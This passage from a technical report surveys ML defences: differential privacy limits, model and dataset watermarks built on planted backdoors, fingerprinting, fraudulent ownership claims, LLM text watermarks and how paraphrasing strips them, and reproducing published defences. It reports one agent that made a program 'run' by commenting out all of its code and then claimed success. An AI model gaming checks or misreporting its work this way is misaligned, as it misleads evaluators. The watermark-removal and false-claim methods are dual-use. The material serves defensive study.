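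Differential privacy also does not hide facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of women in it. Among 100,000 customers, shifting that share by ten percentage points changes at least 10,000 records. A limit of ε = 1 per record then becomes a combined limit of at least ε = 10,000, which is too weak to hide the shift. The company can hide one such share by training on a sample with proportions it fixed beforehand, for example equal numbers of women and men. However, this discards photographs and hides only the shares the company thought to fix.

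The guarantee covers each person's contribution separately, so it also does not account for what relatives' data reveals. Because many skin conditions run in families, photographs of a customer's parents and sisters can reveal something about the customer even if the customer's own are missing.

Finally, the guarantee covers only what the company releases through the private method. It does not protect the stored originals, which a thief could copy without attacking the model, or the photographs that customers send for diagnosis after training. The company has to protect those photographs with encryption, access controls and early deletion.

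## Marking and identifying models, datasets and generated content

Private training limits what a copy of the skin-condition classifier can reveal, but it does not stop a competitor from copying the model, so the company needs a way to prove where a copy came from. Dataset publishers and chatbot developers need similar kinds of proof.

There are four different questions here, and a technique that answers one of them is often useless for the others.

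| Question | Technique | Preparation | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this model a copy of mine? | Model watermark | Plant a secret behaviour in the model or its answers | The suspect model's answers |
| Is this model a copy of mine? | Fingerprint | Usually none before release | The suspect model's answers |
| Did somebody train this model on my data? | Data watermark | Alter some records before sharing the data | The suspect model's answers or parameters |
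| Did somebody train this model on my data? | Dataset inference | None | The suspect model's answers, and the owner's training records |
| Did my model write this? | Output watermark | Use a secret key when generating | The text or image, and the key |
| Which customer leaked it? | A separate mark for each customer | Give every customer a different version | The leaked item, and the list of marks |

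For example, if a partner hospital posts the classifier online, the company recognises it at once and only wants to know which hospital posted it.

### Planting a mark in a model

The simplest model watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants on purpose. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, set out the steps of a well-known scheme from 2018:

1. The owner collects pictures that have nothing to do with the task, such as 100 abstract paintings, and gives each a random wrong label. These are the trigger set.
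2. The owner trains the classifier a little further until it returns those labels.
3. The owner computes a commitment, a short code derived from the model, the pictures and the labels. The code does not reveal them, but nobody can later pass it off as the code for different ones. A trusted service records the date.
4. If a suspicious model appears, a judge sends it the pictures and counts how often it returns the owner's labels.

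A skin-diagnosis model can be watermarked by training it to give chosen labels to a set of paintings. A judge can then check for the watermark through the suspect model's ordinary interface, and the watermark reduces accuracy only slightly. However, paintings and skin photographs have so little in common that the network can handle them separately. A thief who compresses the model, or trains a copy on its answers to skin photographs, may therefore remove the watermark while preserving the model's ability to diagnose.

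Entangled watermarking adds a term to the training loss to make the watermark harder to remove. The owner puts a small pattern on ordinary photographs of one class and trains the model to give them another label. The extra term pushes the network to represent marked and ordinary photographs in similar ways, so removing the mark also damages performance on the ordinary task. In tests by Duddu and colleagues, a watermark of this type reduced accuracy far more than one planted through the data.

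Other loss terms write a message into the model's parameters. The owner might choose 64 secret combinations of the parameters in one layer, then train the model with a penalty until each combination is positive where the message has a 1 and negative where it has a 0. The owner needs the parameters to read the message, and a thief who sells predictions will not hand them over. Liu and colleagues consider these marks easy to remove by shifting the weights, retraining the model or adapting it to another task.

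DAWN (dynamic adversarial watermarking of neural networks) alters a small share of a model's answers without changing the model itself. For each incoming photograph, the service uses the photograph and a secret key to compute a code that determines whether the customer gets the true answer or a particular wrong one. A competitor who trains a copy on thousands of answers also trains it on the wrong ones, and the company can later test the copy for them using the same photographs. Slightly altered versions of a photograph get the same answer as the original. Otherwise, a competitor could send each photograph twice, with a tiny change, and discard those whose answers differed.

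DAWN's deliberate errors are hard to justify in a medical service. A company that altered one answer in 200 and received 10,000 photographs a day would knowingly give 50 wrong diagnoses a day. DAWN also does nothing against somebody who steals the model file, because the file has no mark in it.

### Recognising a model without changing it

IPGuard fingerprints a classifier using its decision boundary, the border in the space of possible images where the predicted label changes. A copy's boundary stays close to the original's, while separately trained classifiers have different boundaries even though they may agree on nearly every ordinary photograph.

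1. The owner takes a photograph that the classifier labels as eczema.
2. Using the gradient, the owner changes the pixels slightly in the direction that narrows the gap between the eczema score and the psoriasis score.
3. The owner repeats this until the two scores are almost equal, and records the image and its label.
4. After doing the same for many photographs, the owner sends them to the suspect model and counts the matching labels.

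The images' distance from the boundary matters because slight fine-tuning can flip the label of an image that lies almost on it, and unrelated models will also agree on the labels of images far from it.

Conferrable adversarial examples are altered images that fool a model and its copies but not unrelated models. To make them, the owner first trains several copies of its classifier on the classifier's outputs, and several unrelated models on the correct labels. The owner then picks photographs, chooses a wrong label for each, and changes the pixels so that the loss for that label falls on the original and its copies and rises on the unrelated models. The owner registers these images and later tests suspect models on them. This takes more computation than IPGuard because the owner has to train the copies and the unrelated models.

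For language models, "fingerprint" often refers to a planted backdoor, which is a watermark in this report's terms. The developer fine-tunes the model to answer a secret, meaningless prompt with a particular string. One matching string is much stronger evidence than one matching label when there are only ten possible labels. If the string is eight random lower-case letters, guessing it at random would take about 209 billion attempts on average.

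Measuring a language model's last layer can also provide a fingerprint without changing the model. This layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With 4,000 internal numbers and 100,000 tokens, all the lists of scores the model can produce lie in a 4,000-dimensional subspace of a 100,000-dimensional space, and a separately trained model has a different subspace. Anyone who collects slightly more than 4,000 such lists can reconstruct the subspace and check whether a suspect model's scores fall inside it. Fine-tuning that leaves the last layer alone does not change the subspace. The check is much harder, or impossible, if the suspect's service returns only text.

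Developers who publish a model's parameters can mark the last layer by adding a small random number to each token's score and keeping these numbers as a key. To check a suspect model, they subtract the unmarked last-layer values from its own, multiply each difference by the matching number in the key, and add the results. The sum is close to zero for a model without the mark and clearly positive for a marked copy. The mark also appears faintly in the model's text, which contains slightly more of the tokens whose scores were raised.

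### Detecting the use of a dataset

Radioactive data is a data watermark that uses faint changes to images, much like those in adversarial examples. The publisher runs each image through an existing network, which represents it as a list of, say, 512 numbers. For each class, the publisher picks a secret random direction in that 512-dimensional space and slightly changes the pixels of the class's images so that their representations move in that direction. A model trained on these images learns to associate each direction with its class.

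To check a suspect model, the publisher aligns the model's internal representation with that of the original network, then computes the cosine of the angle between the secret direction and the suspect's parameters for the class. For an unrelated model, this cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore 4.5 standard deviations above that average and would occur by chance about three times in a million. A publisher who cannot see the parameters can compare the suspect's loss on marked and unmarked versions of the same images.

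Duddu and colleagues also describe a method that leaves the images unchanged. The publisher selects the records that most influence a trained model and later uses membership inference to check whether a given model was trained on them.

Dataset inference needs no preparation. It relies on the fact that a model's training records tend to lie further from its decision boundary than records it was not trained on.

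1. The owner measures how far its own training photographs lie from its classifier's boundaries, and does the same for public photographs that it never used.
2. It trains a small model to distinguish the two groups by these distances.
3. It measures the same photographs on the suspect model and gives the distances to the small model.
4. A statistical test compares the two sets of scores. A clear difference suggests that the suspect learned from the owner's photographs, either directly or through the owner's classifier.

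The test can flag innocent developers whose data merely resembles the owner's. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report effect sizes (a measure of the difference between the two groups) as high as 90% for an unrelated model and as low as 73% for a stolen copy, so no threshold could have separated stolen copies from unrelated models. The test did clear Amazon's face analysis service, with an effect size of zero against a model trained on celebrity photographs. A rival that collected its own similar skin photographs would have less reason to trust the test.

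### How many matches are enough

Suppose a judge sends 100 trigger images to a suspect classifier with ten labels, and it returns the owner's label for 25 of them. If an unrelated model guessed at random, independently for each image, the number of matches X would average 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The chance of at least 25 matches would be

P(X ≥ 25) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(100−k), summed over k from 25 to 100, ≈ 0.000013

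or about 1 in 76,000. An owner who tested 1,000 unrelated models would still have only a 1.3% chance of accusing at least one.

Real models do not guess independently, because they learn similar features from similar data. If one classifier labels an odd picture a frog, others probably will too. The triggers may also resemble each other. In an extreme case, the 100 triggers might be ten groups of ten near-identical images, and a model would match all or none of each group. The average is still 10 matches, but a model now needs to match only three groups to reach 25 or more, which happens by chance 7% of the time.

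Judges can measure real models instead of assuming independent guessing. Liu and colleagues did this for five schemes, using 100 honest triggers each. They made copies by fine-tuning the owner's model on its own answers. The table gives the highest match rate for an unrelated model and the lowest for a copy, on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes of ImageNet.

| Scheme | Unrelated, CIFAR-10 | Copy, CIFAR-10 | Unrelated, ImageNet | Copy, ImageNet |
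|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with unrelated pictures | 10.0% | 48.0% | 15.0% | 32.0% |
| Entangled watermark | 1.8% | 64.0% | 12.0% | 63.0% |
| Backdoor with near-invisible triggers | 23.0% | 100.0% | 30.0% | 100.0% |
| DAWN | 1.0% | 76.0% | 3.0% | 82.0% |
| Conferrable examples | 28.0% | 87.0% | 14.0% | 46.0% |

On CIFAR-10, an unrelated model matched 28% of the conferrable examples. If it had been guessing independently, a match rate that high would occur about once in three million trials.

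The judge still has to choose a threshold. Setting it at the highest rate for unrelated models catches most thieves but puts some innocent developers at risk. Setting it at the lowest rate for copies protects innocent developers, but a thief can get below it by altering the copy a little more. Liu and colleagues consider the average of the two rates the most sensible choice. For the backdoor with unrelated pictures, this average is 29% on CIFAR-10 and 23.5% on ImageNet.

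In the table, the owner's model matched nearly all of its triggers before fine-tuning, except under DAWN, which does not mark the model. After fine-tuning, the copies still matched all of the near-invisible triggers, but as few as a third of the triggers in the backdoor with unrelated pictures. These copies started from the owner's parameters, whereas a competitor who has only the classifier's answers trains a new network, which may never learn a backdoor that those answers do not reveal. Adversarial training and DP-SGD can also weaken backdoor watermarks, because both limit the influence of unusual training examples.

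### False ownership claims

An ownership test also has to protect innocent developers from dishonest accusers. Liu and colleagues (USENIX Security 2024) found that every scheme they attacked could fail at this. The accuser exploits the fact that an adversarial example made for one model often fools others.

1. The accuser trains a classifier and a few further models on data similar to what other developers are likely to use.
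2. It changes ordinary images, by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, until all these models give the same wrong label.
3. It registers the images and labels as the trigger set of its own classifier, with a date.
4. When somebody later releases a classifier for the same task, the accuser demands a test. The innocent classifier makes the same mistakes and appears to be a copy.

An accuser can make a false claim based on dataset inference by shifting its training images away from the decision boundary before training the small model. The shifted images also lie far from the innocent classifier's boundary.

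With the averaged threshold, the false claims succeeded against every scheme on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, innocent models with a different network and different training images matched 94.3% of the triggers when the scheme accepted any wrong label, and 69.3% when it required a particular one. In that setting, only the near-invisible triggers and DAWN resisted the false claims under the strictest threshold. Generating the triggers took less than 20 minutes once the accuser had its models. An accuser could use a classifier with 75.0% accuracy to claim one with 86.3%.

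The attack also worked on Amazon's face analysis service, although the researchers knew nothing about its design or training data. It matched about 68% of the triggers, but random guessing would match half because the task had only two labels. For the entangled watermark, the threshold on this dataset was only 2.9%, since the copies had lost the mark almost entirely.

Several remedies exist, but none is complete:

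- Registering a claim in advance stops a simpler fraud, in which the accuser queries a finished model, finds inputs that make it err and presents them as an old watermark. It does not stop the attack above, in which the accuser registers before the victim's model exists. Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a dated registration, so the simpler fraud was available against all of them.
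- The judge can train unrelated models and run the triggers on them. If they match too, the judge rejects the claim. A determined accuser could extract the judge's models and design triggers around them, so the judge has to limit the number of disputes or charge for them.
- The judge can generate the triggers. For fingerprints this is necessary only when a dispute arises, but a watermark needs the judge's involvement for every model an owner releases. The method does not work for DAWN, whose triggers are customers' queries, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can manipulate the training data.
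- Developers can protect their own models with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 this cut the match rate of false triggers from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the 29% threshold for the backdoor with unrelated pictures. It also lowered accuracy by three points, took 3 to 30 times as long and put the cost on the innocent party.
- Owners can use targeted fingerprints, as *FIT-Print* (2025) proposes. The suspect's answers have to match a specific pattern fixed beforehand, and it is not enough for the two models to behave alike.

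The most practical plan for the skin-condition company is probably to register a dated commitment to the classifier at release and let the judge choose the fingerprint images. This doesn't reduce accuracy and costs very little, but the company can't register the commitment retrospectively.

### Marking generated text

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software then uses those probabilities to pick the next token at random. An output watermark uses a secret key to influence or replace the random choice. The developer has to control the software that picks the tokens, because anyone who downloads the model's parameters can pick them without the key.

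*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) describes and tests three watermarking schemes, including KGW, which dates from 2023. Before generating each token, KGW hashes the previous token to produce an unpredictable number, which it uses to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token and samples as usual. Including a secret key in the hash prevents outsiders from reconstructing the lists, but a detector with the key can reconstruct them and count the green tokens.

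Suppose the company's chatbot has written "This rash is usually" and gives "mild" and "harmless" a 50% chance each as the next word. If only "mild" is green, δ = 2 multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4, which raises its chance to 88%. If a drug name has a 99.9% chance of coming next, and it is red while the alternatives are green, its chance falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore hardly affects words that have to be exact, but those words also provide little evidence of the watermark.

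To test a text of T tokens, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If γ is one half and 140 of 200 tokens are green, z = (140 − 100) / √50 = 5.7. Under independent chance, an unmarked text reaches z = 4 only about once in 32,000 times. Repeated phrases violate that assumption, as similar triggers do for models, unless the detector counts each repetition once.

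Short texts are harder to identify. If 70% of the tokens are green, z is 4.0 for a text of 100 tokens but only 2.8 for one of 50. Editing also lowers z. Replacing a token changes the green list for the next one too, so replacing 50 scattered tokens out of 200 leaves about 100 that no longer favour green. The expected number of green tokens falls from 140 to 120, and z falls to 2.8.

Unigram, a variant with one fixed green list, would lose only the 50 replaced tokens and keep z at 4.2. However, anyone who collects enough watermarked text can work out a fixed list by counting words.

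### SynthID and how well text marks survive

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, avoids a permanent preference for some words by choosing each token in a tournament. As *MirrorMark* (2026) describes it, the software draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them at random. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a value. The candidate with the higher value in each pair advances to the next round, which uses new values, and the final winner becomes the next token.

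With 20 rounds, the software would need about a million candidates for every token, so it is easier to calculate directly how the rounds change the probabilities. If every value is 0 or 1, one round changes a token's probability p to p × (1 + g − S), where g is the token's value and S is the total probability of all tokens with value 1. Suppose "mild" has a 50% chance and value 1, "harmless" 30% and value 0, and "temporary" 20% and value 1. Then S is 0.7, and the probabilities become 65%, 9% and 26%. Another round, or another position in the text, may raise the probability of "harmless" instead. Averaged over all possible values, each token keeps its original probability.

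The detector recomputes the values and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher. Earlier rounds contribute more evidence, so detectors often give them more weight. Google also proposed a neural network that estimates the probability that a text is marked. According to *TextSeal* (2026), no principled threshold on that estimate can guarantee a limit on false accusations, such as at most one in 10,000 documents, whereas a z-score can be calibrated to such a limit.

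The SynthID-Text watermark does not seem to harm text quality. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google watermarked the text for some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in their ratings. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude and saw no effect on content or readability in its own tests.

Paraphrasing can make text watermarks much harder to detect. Tamim and Khan cite WaterPark, a 2025 comparison of ten watermarks under 12 attacks, in which SynthID's detection rate fell from 99.8% on unaltered text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. One round of paraphrasing by ChatGPT reduced every scheme's detection rate to below 30%.

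Tamim and Khan got much worse results in their own test, in which they generated 30 texts with each of three schemes and had a small language model paraphrase them.

| Scheme | Texts detected before paraphrasing | Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark | False alarms on paraphrased human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9 of 30 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 41 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
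| SynthID-Text (open-source version) | 6 of 30 | 58 of 59 | 10 of 184 |

The low detection rates before paraphrasing are probably due more to the test set-up than to the watermarking schemes. The SynthID detector returned "uncertain" for scores between 0.47 and 0.53, a range centred on the average for unmarked text, and 80% of the marked texts scored in that range. The test also did not cover Google's own system. The finding that paraphrasing removes the mark is more convincing, because WaterPark reached a similar result with a larger sample.

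OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, has similar limits. With a 1% false alarm rate, the detector found about 80% of 200-token passages (Rijo, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, 2026). *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports about 95% detection for 400-token passages in some tests, and much worse detection on mathematics. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66% (Business Today, *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*, 2026), and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

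Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. A detector with a 92% detection rate flags 92 of those, along with 9 of the 900 honest essays. If the cheating students replace a quarter of the words, the detector flags only 17 of their essays but still flags 9 honest ones, so about one in three flagged essays is honest.

Even a correctly detected watermark does not establish who wrote a text. Anthropic notes that its mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that Claude's translations carry the mark although the ideas are someone else's. Tamim and Khan add that a mark may come from a model trained on watermarked text, or from forgery. Researchers have also removed the traces a model inherits from watermarked training text while copying a model, so the absence of these traces does not rule out copying.

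### Marking images and audio

Images leave more room for a mark than text, because software can spread a faint pattern over all the pixels. *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports Google's tests of its image mark on 10,000 photographs under 30 common transformations. Trained raters shown a marked image and an almost identical unmarked one could often pick out the marked one for every competing method, but not for SynthID.

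OpenAI also uses SynthID, and *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports an outside check of images posted online in April 2026. The detector found the mark in none of the non-AI images, none of the 145 AI images posted from 21 to 24 April, and 36 of the 55 AI images posted over the next four days, so OpenAI probably began adding it about then. The earlier AI images show that a missing mark is no evidence that a person made the picture.

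Many developers also attach a content credential, a cryptographically signed note in the file that records which tool made the content. The note can hold more detail than a watermark, but a screenshot or a change of file format can remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) therefore describes using both watermarks and credentials, and the company's checking tool gives an inconclusive result if it finds neither. These systems are spreading quickly because European law now requires developers to mark generated content.

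### Tracing a leak to one customer

None of these marks shows which customer obtained a text or a model. Anthropic and OpenAI deliberately leave identifying information out of their text watermarks. To trace a leak, a developer has to give each customer a different version.

For a model file, the company could put a separate set of triggers in each hospital's copy. For a prediction service, it could record which customer received each answer altered by DAWN, then check whose wrong answers a suspicious copy reproduces. For generated text, it could use a different key for each customer, or a multi-bit watermark, which encodes a short message such as an account number.

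Checking a leaked text against many customers' keys increases the risk of a false accusation. If a company gives each of its 10,000 customers a key and counts a z of 4 or more as a match, there is a 27% chance that at least one key matches by accident. To reduce that to 1 in 10,000, it has to require a z of about 5.6. A text with 70% green tokens reaches this at roughly 200 tokens, twice the length needed to check a single key at z = 4.

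Customers can also cooperate to weaken their marks. Two hospitals can compare their model files to see where they differ, then average the parameters. The company could add marks shared by groups of hospitals, so that an averaged file still points to a group, but each extra mark slightly reduces accuracy. A mark also identifies only the account that received the item, so if somebody stole a hospital's password, the trace leads to the hospital and not the thief.

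## Getting published defences to run

After choosing its defences, the skin-condition company needs software that applies them. Researchers usually publish a defence as a paper with code written to produce the paper's results on a standard dataset. Making that code work in a pipeline takes several steps, and many published defences fail at one of them.

### From a paper to a working component

Suppose the company wants to use a published filter that removes outliers from its customers' photographs before training.

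1. Find the code. The researchers' own release is the best starting point, because someone else's version may differ from the method in the paper.
2. Rerun the original experiment with the same data, settings and software versions, and compare the result with the paper's. If the two differ, the company's own photographs can't be the cause.
3. Adapt the code to the company's photographs and network, then test it again.
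4. Package it in a container, which bundles a program with the exact software it needs. One defence can then use an old version of Python while the next uses a new one.
5. Connect it to the next stage. Training expects a dataset, so the filter has to produce one.

The last step depends on structural composability, meaning that a defence's inputs and outputs fit the adjacent steps. Sharma and colleagues set six requirements for the defences they added to Landseer. The table gives a problem they met with each requirement.

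| Requirement | Meaning | A problem they met |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Anyone can get the code | They found no public code for the fingerprinting method IPGuard |
| Reproducible | The code runs and gives the paper's results on the original data | They could not repair the code for radioactive data |
| Replicable | It gives consistent results with other data or modified code | An outlier detector worked on its original datasets but not on CIFAR-10 |
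| Self-contained | It runs in an isolated environment, such as a container | A backdoor watermark from 2018 needed outdated software that was hard to package |
| Extensible | It works with other datasets of the same kind and other network designs | DP-SGD did not work with one standard network, ResNet-18 |
| Modular | It fits into a stage with defined inputs and outputs | One method applied before training dictated how the later training had to work |

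A defence can be replicable without being reproducible. Sharma and colleagues could not recreate the original set-up for TRADES, which relied on an old version of CUDA, the software that runs programs on Nvidia's chips, but they got consistent results from the official code in a newer environment.

They accepted a rerun if its result was within 3% of the published figure, which they consider normal variation between runs. Exact matches are rare because training involves random choices and different chips round numbers differently. When they had to update old code, they repeated the original experiment and applied the same limit.

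A single limit on the gap between published and rerun results does not suit every measure. Few users will notice if a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. If a backdoor defence should cut the attack success rate to 1% and a rerun gives 4%, the gap is also three percentage points, but four times as many attacks succeed. The company should set a separate limit for each measure and repeat each experiment to see how much the results vary.

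Landseer keeps a reproduction record for each defence, listing the source of the code, the datasets the defence supports, the published and rerun results, and the input and output files. If a defence later performs badly alongside another, this baseline shows whether it worked properly alone.

### What happened to 35 defences

Sharma and colleagues tried to take 35 published techniques through this process.

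| Step | Techniques left | Why others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 35 | |
| Public code | 24 | 11 had none |
| Suitable for images | 20 | 4 handled only tables of records |
| Replicable | 14 | 6 had faults the team could not repair |
| Integrated into Landseer | 11 | 3 did not fit with the other tools |

The team blames bugs for the six failures, but in its notes on individual techniques it describes only two as having code that couldn't be fixed. It gives other reasons for five more: missing files, poor documentation, outdated software, low accuracy on CIFAR-10, and results that did not carry over from the original data. The totals differ because the notes cover 37 entries rather than 35.

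These reasons matter when deciding whether to try a defence again. The two unrepairable programs are probably not worth the effort. The four techniques for tables could suit a bank that assesses loan applications. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training code was left out because its software framework did not match the other tools, so a company that already uses that framework may have no trouble with it.

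Some of the 11 needed only a container. For others, the team had to update Python 2 code to Python 3 or move a watermark from one machine learning framework to another. Anyone who makes a change that large should test the result as a new implementation.

### Connecting a defence to the next stage

Working code may still produce the wrong kind of output. One outlier filter returned a list of zeros and ones, with ones marking the suspicious records, but the training program needed a cleaned dataset. Sharma and colleagues added a short adapter that deletes the marked records and saves the rest.

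The code for a backdoor watermark had the opposite problem, because it marked images during training. The team changed it to create the marked dataset beforehand, so that any training method could use it.

Adapters cannot fix a defence that spans two stages. In adversarial contrastive pre-training, a method from 2020, developers first train a network without labels to make it robust, then fine-tune it for the real task. The fine-tuning has to suit the partly trained model from the first phase, so a company that wanted to follow pre-training with DP-SGD or a fairness penalty would have to redesign the training.

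Two compatible defences may still use different optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. Landseer keeps each paper's original optimiser, so if a combination performs badly, the cause may be the optimiser rather than either defence.

An adaptation can also break a privacy guarantee without causing an error. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each photograph's internal values using the average of its batch. One photograph can then affect the gradients of all the others, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that photograph's total influence. Accuracy might look normal even though the stated ε is wrong, so the company has to check the assumptions behind the guarantee as well as the results. Sharma and colleagues changed how batch normalisation worked before they ran DP-SGD on a ResNet-20 network.

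### Comparing reproduction rates

Sharma and colleagues contrast their own success rate of about 40% with about 20% in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which examined ten years of machine learning papers from four leading security conferences. The 40% is a share of all the techniques surveyed, while the 20% is a share of the papers with public code.

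| | Sharma and colleagues | Olszewski and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 35 defences | 744 papers that use machine learning |
| With public code | 24 (69%) | 298 (40%) |
| Successful reruns | 14 | 59 |
| Successes as a share of the whole sample | 40% | 8% |
| Successes as a share of those with code | 58% | 20% |
| Allowed difference from the published result | 3% | 5% |
| Limit on effort | None stated | One hour of set-up and debugging, ten hours of training |

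Calculated on the same basis, the gap is wider than the published comparison suggests, even though Sharma and colleagues allowed a smaller difference. Several things could explain this. Olszewski and colleagues gave up after an hour of debugging, which would rarely be enough to move a program to another framework. They counted only matches with the published results, whereas the 14 successes in Landseer include defences that worked only in a changed setting. Their sample also includes many systems built for other purposes, such as detecting malware, while Landseer's contains only defences, chosen to represent each family and often well known. The figures therefore don't show that defences are easier to reproduce than other research.

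Of the 298 code releases, 56% did not run, 18% ran but lacked necessary settings or outputs, and 4% gave different results. The most common problem was that software the code depended on had changed since publication, and the researchers had often not recorded which versions they used. Some releases lacked data or scripts. One program printed only "DONE!", and another release had more than 70 files, no instructions and a disabled main program.

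The company can check most of this in a few minutes before it commits to a defence. It should look for exact software versions, a command for each published result, the data or a way to get it, and a trained model. Only 17% of the releases included a trained model. Without one, the company has to repeat the training before it can check any of the results.

### What a reproducibility badge is worth

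Many conferences now run artifact evaluation, in which volunteers test the code and data behind accepted papers and award badges. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 releases from the ACSAC and WiSec conferences that had earned a badge for reproduced results. About two thirds still ran, some after small edits, while 24% did not run and 10% needed hardware or software that the study team lacked. Some releases had relied on data that the researchers never released.

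The way a conference reviews code seems to affect whether the code runs. At ACSAC, where reviewers and authors spend a month exchanging problems and corrections, reviewed code was more likely to run than unreviewed code. At WiSec, where authors submit once and wait for a verdict, the study found no clear difference. The review process may not fully explain the ACSAC result, because careful authors may be more willing to submit their code. A badge shows that the code once worked for somebody else, but the company still has to run it itself.

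### Using AI agents to do the work

Much of this work consists of repeatedly installing software, reading error messages and trying again. AI agents can do some of it. On CORE-Bench, a test in which agents rerun code that is known to work, recent models score close to the maximum.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, set a harder test with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They chose one result per paper in advance and gave each agent a computing budget, the paper and whatever its authors had released. The table also gives their estimate of how common each kind of release is, from a sample of 687 papers.

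| What the paper's authors released | Share of papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| Data but no code | 13% | 15% |

The four agents did not use the strongest models available, and stronger models would probably succeed more often. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, which suggests that agents often stopped too early. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures.

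Agents can also report success when they have not achieved it. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026), an agent got a program to run by commenting out all of its code. The agent, which used a small model from 2024, set up 28% of the releases that Olszewski and colleagues had managed to run. It also reported success on many that that team could not run. Some of those successes may be real, since the team had stopped after an hour, but the company can't assume so.

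Clear criteria help. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a detailed scoring guide instead of the official badge definitions, and exact agreement on badges rose by 10.6 to 28.3 percentage points. Salunkhe and colleagues had a separate model trace every reported number to the run that produced it, and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. The company can set the target result before the agent starts, keep all logs and recalculate the final score from the saved predictions.

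### Security flaws in research code

Code that reproduces a paper's results may still be unsafe to deploy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani, 2026) ran automated scanners on 1,388 code releases from leading security conferences and got about 132,000 warnings. Of the warnings then reviewed in context, 44.8% were relevant to security. Artifact evaluation does not normally check for such flaws.

The most common warning, found in 611 releases, was about code that loads data in a way that could let an attacker run commands. Loading files in Python's pickle format carries this risk. The published code for DAWN, the watermark that alters some of a model's answers, used pickle files, which Sharma and colleagues replaced with a simpler format when they adapted the code.

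Such a flaw may be harmless in a laboratory, where researchers create every file, but it becomes dangerous if a customer can supply the file. Rani counts a flaw as exploitable only if the program runs the affected code, an attacker can control what reaches that code, and the attack needs no unrealistic access. The company can apply these tests to each warning. It should also run the code in an isolated environment from the start, because installation scripts can cause harm too. Olszewski and colleagues found a release that switched off one of the computer's standard protections against attack and never switched it back on.

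### Starting from a library

A library is often a better starting point than code from a single paper, because its developers have already put many techniques into a common format. The table shows what the 11 libraries surveyed by Waheed and colleagues contain.

| Area | Library | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Evasion and poisoning attacks, defences, some privacy attacks |
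| Security | CleverHans, DEEPSEC | Tests of robustness to attack |
| Security | TrojanZoo | Mainly backdoor attacks |
| Privacy | Opacus, DPMLBench | Differentially private training and benchmarks |
| Privacy | ML-Doctor | Membership inference, attribute inference, model inversion and model extraction |
| Privacy | ML Privacy Meter | Membership inference |
| Fairness | AIF360, Fairlearn | Fairness techniques |
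| Explanations | Captum | Explanation methods |

Five of the 11 libraries have detailed guides for people who want to add a technique, and one has a minimal guide. The survey did not check whether anyone still maintains the libraries, so the company should check each one's last release date, unanswered bug reports and supported PyTorch versions.

All except DPMLBench have a consistent interface, but the interfaces differ between libraries. The company could train its classifier with Opacus and attack it with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but it would have to write the connecting code and make sure both used the same data and settings.

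None of the 11 libraries can test how a defence against one risk affects risks in other areas, for example whether private training makes a classifier easier to fool. Waheed and colleagues built their own library, Amulet, for such tests. Its attacks and defences generally take a PyTorch model as input, and users can run an attack for a different risk directly on a defended model. Amulet covers eight risks but includes no defence against attribute inference or distribution inference.

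## Testing one defence, and what the tests have in common

Once the skin-condition company has working code, it must test whether each defence protects its own classifier. Researchers score each family of defences differently, but their tests follow much the same procedure. Some tests with different purposes use the same measurement.

### The common procedure

A test of a single defence has five steps:

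1. Fix the attacker's powers. The company's threat model already lists them. For example, the customer who plants a backdoor can upload photographs but cannot change the training code.
2. Choose the strongest attack within those powers, including attacks that exploit the way the defence works.
3. Run the attack on a model without the defence. This baseline shows how much the defence could improve.
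4. Run the same attack on the defended model, and report the result together with the model's utility.
5. Repeat everything with several random seeds, which determine the model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples, and report how much the results vary.

Duddu and colleagues tested their small image classifiers in this way. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations for the defended models.

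| Defence | Score | Clothing, undefended | Clothing, defended | Faces, undefended | Faces, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning against backdoors | Attack success rate | 99.95% | 9.9% ± 0.2 | 99.98% | 56.6% ± 37.8 |
| Pruning against backdoors | Attack success rate | 99.95% | 66.4% ± 21.3 | 99.98% | 8.6% ± 16.4 |
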